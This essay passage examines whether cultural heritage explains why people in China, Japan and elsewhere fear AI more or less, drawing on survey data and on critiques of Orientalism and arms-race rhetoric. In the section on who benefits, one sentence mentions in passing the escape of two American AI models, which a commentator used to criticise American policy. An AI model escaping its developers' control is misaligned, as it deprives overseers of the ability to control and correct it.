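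Polls partly support this. Far fewer Japanese than Americans were mainly concerned about AI, and in the Melbourne survey Japan tied with China for the lowest average concern about a list of possible harms. But in the same survey, 70% of Japanese respondents felt worried about AI, 37% felt excited, and 28% were willing to trust it, a lower share than in any other country except Finland.

These results may reflect how people in Japan answer surveys. In Stanford HAI's chart of the 2025 Ipsos results, Japan has some of the lowest levels of agreement across eight statements, including those about excitement and those about nervousness. Respondents who avoid strong answers would produce that pattern, and would also tend to tell Pew that they were equally concerned and excited, as 55% did. If so, Japan's figures are weak evidence of whether Astro Boy made people less worried about AI.

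Research on robots is also inconclusive. Yam and colleagues acknowledge that some comparisons have found people in the East more positive than people in the West, while others, such as a 2007 study by Bartneck and colleagues, found the opposite. Much of the evidence they cite of positive attitudes in Asia comes from single-country studies. Korean doctors liked the idea of AI in medicine, for example, and workers in China thought an algorithm assigned tasks more fairly than a person did. Without a Western comparison group, such studies cannot establish that Asians are more accepting.

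Affection for one gentle machine need not extend to every machine. A nursing-home resident who loves Paro, a robotic baby seal that Japanese carers use for therapy, can still distrust an AI system that decides on a pension.

Japan is also only one country, and the three polls did not ask what fiction people had seen.

### Trust in safeguards

China's attitudes more closely match those of India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, none of which has a Confucian heritage. When the Melbourne researchers asked whether current laws and safeguards were enough to make AI safe, agreement was highest in these five countries and China, at about 70% in each. People in the same six countries were also the most likely to put AI's benefits above its risks.

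Pew's survey results fit this too. Poushter and colleagues found that 89% of adults in India and 72% in Israel trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and few in either country were mainly concerned about AI. Trust was lower in the United States (44%) and Greece (22%), and about half of adults in each were mainly concerned.

The Melbourne team also built a statistical model of the factors associated with trust in AI systems. Confidence in institutions and safeguards had a coefficient of 0.62, so people one standard deviation higher on this measure were about 0.62 standard deviations higher in their trust of AI, with the other factors held constant. The coefficients were 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for perceived risks. The parents in China who let their children use AI toys because they assumed the government had checked them were relying on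 confidence in institutions.

But the same people answered all these questions in one survey, and someone who likes AI may judge both the technology and its regulators favorably. In China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, people may also hesitate to say in a survey that the government has failed to protect them. This is less likely in India and Nigeria, which have competitive elections. South Korea does not fit the pattern well, because it was the most hopeful of the rich countries even though only 37% of people there thought safeguards were adequate.

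### What a few dozen countries can show

Comparisons with other countries rule out the strongest versions of the Confucian explanation. Nigeria is more hopeful about AI than China, so a society doesn't have to be Confucian to be at ease with AI. Nor is Confucian heritage enough to prevent worry, since Japan shares it and is as worried as the United States.

Comparing countries is a poor way to identify causes, because countries differ in too many ways at once. China has a Confucian heritage, recent growth, high trust in safeguards, heavy state promotion and a large AI industry, and a poll of 30 or 40 countries cannot separate the effects of all these factors. South Korea, Japan and Singapore are also not three independent tests, since they have long traded with one another and exchanged films, comics and fashions.

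A pattern among countries can also be reversed among individuals. In the Melbourne survey, people with higher incomes trusted AI more than people with lower incomes, but rich countries trusted it less than poorer ones, so it would be wrong to infer from the national averages that money makes people wary. Similarly, even if more collectivist countries were calmer, the more collectivist people within each country might be more anxious.

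National averages also hide large differences within countries. Pew Research Center found that 59% of people aged 50 and over in Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. That 41-point gap is larger than the 34-point gap between the United States and South Korea.

### When "culture" means nationality

Psychologists could avoid some of these problems by measuring each person's beliefs, but many infer them from nationality instead. *Whose Values Are AI Models Aligning With?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on culture and AI using the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions, which describe whole societies. It presents Western cultures as individualist and Eastern ones as collectivist.

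Uncertainty avoidance, the dimension that concerns how strongly people prefer rules and stability, might explain why Japan is wary and China is not, but it doesn't fit Sweden and Finland. The review describes it as high in Japan and Germany but low in China and the Nordic countries. Yet in the Melbourne survey only 32% of people in Sweden and Finland put AI's benefits above its risks, fewer than in either Japan or Germany. With six dimensions to choose from, a researcher can usually find one that fits a particular pair of countries.

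In a comparison of 52 people in Germany with 60 in China, participants judged 71 possible futures with AI, and the Chinese group was more optimistic about the benefits to society. Attributing this difference to Chinese collectivism would be an assumption, because sorting people by country does not show which of them are collectivists. The groups also may not represent their countries, since they were convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to recruit.

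The study also compared how much perceived risk and perceived benefit counted towards people's overall judgement of a future. In the Chinese group they counted about equally, with weights of 0.46 for risk and 0.48 for benefit. In the German group benefit counted about twice as much as risk, with weights of 0.72 and 0.34. Risk therefore mattered more to the Chinese participants' judgements than to the Germans', so disregard for risk does not explain why the Chinese participants were more hopeful.

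Larger samples can still be badly matched. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) surveyed 829 people about which ethical principles they wanted AI to follow. Two-thirds of its 205 Chinese participants were under 35, compared with 30% of its 246 Americans. Younger adults are less concerned about AI in most of the countries Pew surveyed, so a difference between the two groups could be an effect of age rather than culture.

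AI systems also mistakenly infer people's values from their nationality. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares the personal advice that three AI systems gave to users from different countries with answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. In their advice, the systems treated Japanese users as more group-minded than Japanese respondents say they are. Essayists who explain Japanese or Chinese attitudes by collectivism may be relying on the same outdated picture.

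### Studies that get closer to individual beliefs

Research that measures individuals' values offers some evidence against the collectivist explanation. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion about ChatGPT, cites work by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues in which more individualist people had more positive attitudes to AI. If the same held in China, collectivism would make people there less positive, but it might not hold there. The ChatGPT study itself follows Hofstede in treating culture as a property of whole societies, which is reasonable for comparing societies but cannot explain why one person is calmer than a neighbour.

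Yam and colleagues propose a mechanism that researchers could test on individuals. Like Song's, their explanation starts from the belief that humans are special, but it separates the symbolic threat that machines can pose to that special status from the realistic threat they can pose to jobs and livelihoods. Their argument from religion mostly concerns the symbolic threat, whereas extinction would be the most extreme realistic threat.

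The same review points to a way of studying inherited culture without comparing countries. It cites research by Thomas Talhelm, who found that people from historically rice-growing parts of China, where farmers had to share water and labour, thought in more interdependent ways than people from wheat-growing parts. Both groups live under the same government and see much the same media. If interdependence makes people calmer about AI, people from rice-growing areas should be calmer than people from wheat-growing areas with similar incomes and schooling.

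None of these studies was designed to measure fear of extinction or permanent loss of control. The closest is *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), a Stanford study that asked Chinese, European American and African American participants what their ideal AI would be like. Chinese participants cared less than European Americans about controlling AI and more about feeling connected to it. They were also more open to AI having autonomy, spontaneity and emotions. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for demographics and familiarity with AI.

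This is the best experimental support for the idea that people in China picture AI more as a companion than as a servant. The gap between Chinese and European American participants was about 1.25 points on the rating scale for connection, but only 0.44 for control. African Americans were close to European Americans on control but fell between the other two groups on connection, so the answers do not divide simply by country.

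A person describing an ideal AI is imagining one that turned out well, and may feel quite differently about one that did not. On average, the Chinese participants also wanted to control AI, so the study is not evidence that they would accept losing that control permanently.

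## Are these cultural explanations stereotypes?

Some of these explanations are stereotypes. A claim about how "the Chinese" see machines is a stereotype when no evidence about actual people in China could count against it, and several popular essays on AI make such claims. Critics also accuse cultural explanations of presenting political rivalry as a conflict between peoples, of treating one side's views as reasoned and the other's as merely a product of culture, and of serving the interests of companies and governments. Each accusation fits some of these explanations, but none proves that culture has no effect on how much people fear AI.

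### Orientalism and techno-Orientalism

In *Orientalism* (1978), the Palestinian scholar Edward Said argued that Western academics portrayed "the East" as backward, feminine and barbaric, which made the West look modern and progressive. Said wrote mainly about the Middle East and North Africa, and thought these portrayals reflected how the West saw itself much more than what the people there were like.

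**Techno-Orientalism** is the same habit applied to technology. In *Hot Take*, an episode of their podcast The Good Robot, Drage and McInerney trace the term to the scholars Morley and Robins and to Western reactions to Japan in the 1980s. Western writers and film-makers began to portray parts of Asia as technologically advanced but morally deficient. McInerney's main example is the film *Blade Runner*, which uses Asian imagery as scenery for a grim future where people and manufactured copies are hard to tell apart. She doubts this is an accident, because people in Britain and the United States have long described Asians as machine-like.

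The claim that people in China are at ease with intelligent machines can sound like the insulting stereotype that Chinese people are like machines. Gai Fei's remark about friendly immortals instead compares machines to spirits. A reader who sees only a headline about China not fearing AI could take it either way.

Today's cultural explanations are often flattering to China. The Asia Times article, for example, praised China as "culturally prepared" for superintelligence. But flattering generalizations can be as careless as hostile ones, and an American essayist who envies Daoist calm may mainly be criticizing California.

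A related idea, Sinofuturism, presents China as the place where the future is happening. Conn's *Sinofuturism and Chinese Science Fiction* describes it as a concept that Western observers applied to China, unlike Afrofuturism, which developed among the people it is about. Chinese authors and artists have since adopted the label for various purposes of their own.

Outsiders' expectations also affect which Chinese books foreigners get to read. In Conn's special issue, the translator Gwennaël Gaffric says that many American media outlets searched Liu Cixin's novels for a "Chinese" view of the future, as though one author represented a whole culture. Gaffric adds that French publishers want Chinese dystopias, which are scarce, and show little interest in books that don't match their idea of China. Selina Xu and other writers on AI prefer to cite Chinese optimism, but books chosen to fit either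 expectation will seem to confirm it.

### One mind for 1.4 billion people

Essentialism is the belief that a group has a fixed inner nature that explains what its members do. Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak introduced a series of essays on Chinese technology for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies. They complain that popular accounts treat China as a monolith and leave out resistance within the country, such as gig workers speaking out about their conditions and a lively public debate about facial recognition in residential complexes.

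A claim about average Chinese attitudes leaves room for people who differ from the average, unlike a claim about a single "Chinese mind". In the 2025 Ipsos poll, about 87% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Even if that figure held for all adults in the country, well over a hundred million of them would not agree.

The charge of essentialism therefore applies to the Asia Times article and to the parts of Song's essay that generalize from some philosophers to "the Chinese", but not to Gai, who says only that Chinese spirits are often benign, or to a survey that reports an average difference.

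Chinese writers have made essentialist claims too. They have argued about the "Chinese national character" (*guominxing*, 國民性) for more than a century. *From the ‘Chinese National Character’ Debates of Yesterday*, an essay in the Made in China Journal, traces the dispute from the last years of the Qing dynasty. Yan Fu, Liang Qichao and others took up the French sociologist Gustave Le Bon's theory that every people has a stable "soul" that determines its political institutions. Le Bon's Chinese admirers concluded that the Chinese were slavish and needed an enlightened autocrat. By the 1930s critics were calling for political and economic explanations instead, and the Communists' class analysis then prevailed for decades.

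Cultural explanations returned in the 1980s. In *The Deep Structure of Chinese Society* (1982), the Taiwanese academic Sun Lungkee wrote that Chinese people have no conception of a rational soul, only a "heart" (*xin*, 心) that gets in the way of rational thought. Sun concluded that they could not organise themselves. In 1988 the Hong Kong socialist Au Loong Yu replied that Western countries owed their democratic reforms to mass struggles, not to a deep structure of democratic values.

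Recent essays on AI use a similar method to reach a more flattering conclusion. For Sun, the *xin* explained why Chinese people could not govern themselves, while Li Chenyang wants engineers to give AI a *xin* so that it will be kind. An inherited trait that can explain both political failure and readiness for superintelligence explains neither very well. Au's reply applies to AI as well, because it is about what people have experienced and what they can do about it.

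### From rival governments to rival peoples

In the 2024 article *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney argues that talk of an AI arms race turns a contest between two states into a clash between two civilisations. The phrase comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who predicted in 1993 that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be cultural. Huntington thought these would be harder to settle than political or economic conflicts because people cannot change what they are. McInerney coined "Yellow Techno-Peril" to connect the arms race with older Western fears of being overrun or controlled by China.

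McInerney's evidence is mainly the language of American officials, which she interprets with ideas from Asian American studies. Her earlier essay, *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, quotes a 2021 report by a national commission on AI, which said the "AI competition is also a values competition", and a 2017 Pentagon report, which warned that giving China access to the same technologies could cost the United States its superiority. A few quotations can illustrate a way of talking but don't show how common it is.

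*Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline from the AI Now Institute, lists 50 statements and events between 2017 and 2023, only two of which appeal to an inherited religion or philosophy. In 2019 Craig Smith, a podcast host and former New York Times journalist, attributed China's advantage in data to the Communist Party and "Confucian culture". In 2023 Richard Moore, an American general, said the US military's approach to AI was more ethical than its adversaries' because the United States is a "Judeo-Christian society". Most of the other entries are about competition law, investment, chips or military spending. The institute chose the entries to show how companies use the arms race to resist regulation, so they are not a fair sample of everything Americans said.

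News coverage seems to have been even drier. CSET looked for four common frames in articles about AI companies and found no identifiable frame in more than 95% of them. Talk of clashing civilisations can therefore have appeared in fewer than one article in twenty. But the articles that did use one of the four frames mentioned political leaders and chief executives most often, and these people usually have more influence on policy than business reporters do.

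These counts are also old. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) describes the reaction to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in early 2025, when Shyam Sankar, a senior executive at the American software company Palantir, told investment analysts that "we are at war with China". McInerney's argument is therefore a better account of how some powerful Americans talk than of American coverage in general.

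A "values competition" also doesn't have to be a racial one, since a person can object to one-party rule without having any opinion about Confucianism. McInerney agrees, and she condemns the Chinese state's repression herself, but she worries that criticism of a government slides into suspicion of a people. Her example is the China Initiative, a US government campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. By her account, about 88% of the defendants were of Chinese origin and very few prosecutions succeeded. The 88% figure alone proves little, because the campaign was looking for people who spied for China. The failed prosecutions are more troubling, since they suggest that investigators often acted on weak evidence.

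One way to tell whether a sentence is about China's government or its society is to replace "China" or "the Chinese" with the government's name. A sentence about the Communist Party's use of AI for surveillance still makes sense after the change, but Moore's remark does not, because it is about the religious roots of whole societies.

### Misunderstandings and excuses

If people in China are calm because of their civilisation, negotiating with them over AI catastrophe may look pointless. McInerney cites a 2020 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, which argues that perceived differences between East and West hold back cooperation on AI, and that people usually underestimate how much of the problem comes from misunderstanding rather than real disagreement about values.

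In one small example, China's 2017 development plan set a goal for the country to become a *zhuyao* (主要) centre of AI innovation by 2030. *Zhuyao* can mean "major" or "main", and Chinese has no articles to distinguish "a" from "the". Some translators wrote "the world's primary AI innovation center". That November Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, told a security summit that China would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. His remark is the first entry in the AI Now Institute's timeline.

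A similar mistake about fear could do more harm. An American official who believed that Chinese culture prevents people from fearing AI might never propose a joint limit, although senior Chinese scientists have already signed red lines with Western colleagues. People can make such agreements without sharing a philosophy. Yi Zeng takes ideas from Wang Yangming, unlike Geoffrey Hinton, but both supported the same one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.

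Two governments could understand each other perfectly and still race to develop AI, because each wants stronger weapons and richer companies. The United States deliberately limits chip sales to China, and better understanding could not resolve that dispute.

Even an accurate account of a culture can be misused. In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), the philosopher of technology Pak-Hang Wong describes how people can use culture to escape an ethical demand. They may say that the local culture lacks the value behind the demand, such as privacy, or that it holds a conflicting one, such as a belief that state intervention is good.

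A company could make the same excuse about catastrophe, saying it need not spend much on safety because people in China do not mind the risk. The surveys contradict this, since most of Corvino and Li's students and most Chinese respondents in the Melbourne survey favoured regulation. Wong still thinks culture matters to ethics. Human rights are one common standard for AI, and Wong argues that people who rely on them have to consider cultural values too, partly because a standard that ignores those values may not work outside the West.

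### Reasons for one side, culture for the other

People usually discuss Hinton's arguments when he warns about extinction, but when a Chinese professor is calm about it, they may discuss Laozi instead of the professor's reasons. This can make the Chinese view seem like a product of upbringing rather than reasoning. Yao Zhongqiu treats the Western view the same way when he traces Western fear to the biblical creation story without answering the arguments for that fear.

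Knowing where a belief comes from does not show whether it is true. A man may check for gas leaks every night because his grandmother's house burned down, but he still has to sniff the air to find out whether there is one.

A fair comparison would consider both the reasons and the background behind attitudes on each side. Some people in China have reasons, good or bad, for being calm, such as doubting that machines will surpass humans or trusting the state to shut AI down if necessary. American alarm also has a background, which includes films and organisations that campaign about extinction.

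European history is another reason to be cautious about explaining fear by religion. According to the book excerpt published by Big Think, many people in Western Europe resisted Hindu-Arabic numerals, and the microscope and the steam engine caused anxiety across the continent. Even if Christianity was behind these fears, Christians got over them, so something else must explain why some fears last and others fade.

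This criticism applies to Song's essay only where Song extends the calm of philosophers to the Chinese public. Many of the calm people in the essay are philosophers, and they give arguments for their views, including arguments taken from the *Book of Changes*.

American worry about AI needs explaining at least as much as Chinese hope does. In the Pew survey, Americans were much more likely than people in the median country to be mainly concerned about AI, so it is lopsided to ask why China is calm as if alarm were normal.

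### Who benefits from the explanation

The excerpt on Big Think comes from *Machine Decision Is Not Final* (2025), a collection on AI in China edited by Anna Greenspan, Bogna Konior, Benjamin Bratton and Amy Ireland. It warns that claims of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy can serve business and "bolster geopolitical aspirations". It notes that officials and company leaders in China hope AI will fix the flaws of a centrally planned economy, which gives them a reason to favour such claims.

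Governments and writers sometimes encourage foreigners' clichés about their own countries. Huang called this self-Orientalism when Chinese science fiction writers did it, and Drage and McInerney discuss the same habit in "Cool Japan", the use of manga and anime to promote Japan abroad. A state that wants to export robots may be happy for customers to think its people have a special understanding of robots.

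American companies benefit from a different version of the same idea. If nobody in China objects to AI, regulating it at home seems to help a rival. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an advertisement that told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". It also quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, such talk protects companies by making any demand for accountability look harmful to the nation.

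Beijing and Silicon Valley can therefore both benefit from the belief that people in China do not fear AI, but the belief may still be true. Alarm can also be useful even if the event behind it is real, as when Zhong Yan used the escape of two American models to criticise American policy.

### Chinese authors and Western defaults

Many of these explanations come from scholars who know Chinese thought well, including Song, Yao, Gai and Li, whereas Said wrote about Western academics who described other people. A Chinese philosopher who uses the *Zhuangzi* to think about AI is doing much the same thing as an American who uses Aristotle. McInerney says that her own view of racism comes from the Chinese diaspora, and that someone who grew up in China would see these matters very differently.

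Chinese writers have made some of these generalisations themselves, which weakens the suggestion that the whole subject is a Western fantasy. However, a generalisation is not true just because a Chinese writer made it, as Sun Lungkee's book shows.

Ignoring cultural differences can also be parochial. In *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots* (Hui and Gardels), the philosopher Yuk Hui argues that technology has no single, universal meaning. Hui calls the way a worldview enters into technology "cosmotechnics". In Hui's account, Chinese thought unites the *dao* with *qi* (器, "tool"), whereas the modern West treats tools as a means of mastering nature. As an example, Hui says that Western medicine treats the body somewhat like a mechanism, while traditional Chinese medicine tries to restore its harmony.

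Writers make the mistake Hui warns against when they treat American ideas about AI as the neutral standard and Chinese ideas as the ones that need a cultural explanation, or when they assume that all societies want the same future. Hui opposes the "singularity", the runaway technological change that some people in Silicon Valley look forward to, and wants many different paths instead.

Hui's contrast between a West concerned with fixed essences and a China concerned with relations is as sweeping as anything the critics attack. But Hui admits that "every generalization at this scale encounters exceptions", and does not use the contrast to explain poll results. Hui also says that China's modernisers have enthusiastically adopted the Western meaning of technology for the past 150 years. If so, the older philosophy cannot easily explain the present mood, though it might help people imagine another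 kind of technology.

A generalisation can sound like a stereotype and still be true. "The Dutch are tall" is true today in the sense that the Dutch are, on average, among the tallest people in the world. It would be false if it meant that every Dutch person is tall, or that the Dutch have always been tall, because in the early nineteenth century Dutch men were shorter than many other Europeans. Similarly, polls support "People in China are hopeful about AI" as a statement about averages, but they don't show that this hope has an ancient cause.

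### Telling a testable claim from a stereotype

Because tone is a poor test of whether a claim is a stereotype, it is better to ask whom the claim describes, how anyone could measure the cultural trait, what result would refute the claim, and whether its author would explain other people's attitudes in the same way.

A good test case is Smith's 2019 claim that the Party and Confucian culture allow Chinese data to train AI "with little of the resistance met in the West". By comparison, Song's argument about humanity's place in the world can be reworded as a prediction that adults in China who place humans above other living things worry more about superintelligence than adults of the same age and schooling who do not.

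| Question | Smith's sentence | The prediction based on Song |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it describe? | "China", with no particular group or period | Adults in China at the time of the survey |
| How could one measure the trait? | It gives no way to tell Confucian culture from obedience to the Party | By asking about humans, animals and nature before mentioning AI |
| What would refute it? | Unclear, since a defender could blame any protest on Western influence | Equal worry in both groups, or less worry among those who place humans higher |
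| Does it treat other people in the same way? | No, it gives the West's resistance no cultural cause | Yes, Americans could answer the same questions |

Smith's sentence fails as a cultural explanation, but its claim about resistance can be checked, and it looks doubtful. Surveillance and loss of privacy were the top AI risks among Corvino and Li's students, and Whittaker and her co-authors point to public debate about facial recognition in China. Smith might still be right that such objections seldom stop anyone from using the data, but the Party's power would be enough to explain that without appealing to Confucianism.

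The prediction based on Song could easily be false. Yi Zeng does not place humans at the top either, but worries about superintelligence partly because of how humans treat animals. If many people reason as Zeng does, those who see humans as one species among others will be more worried. A survey of about a thousand people, split fairly evenly between the two views, could detect a difference of ten percentage points in either direction.
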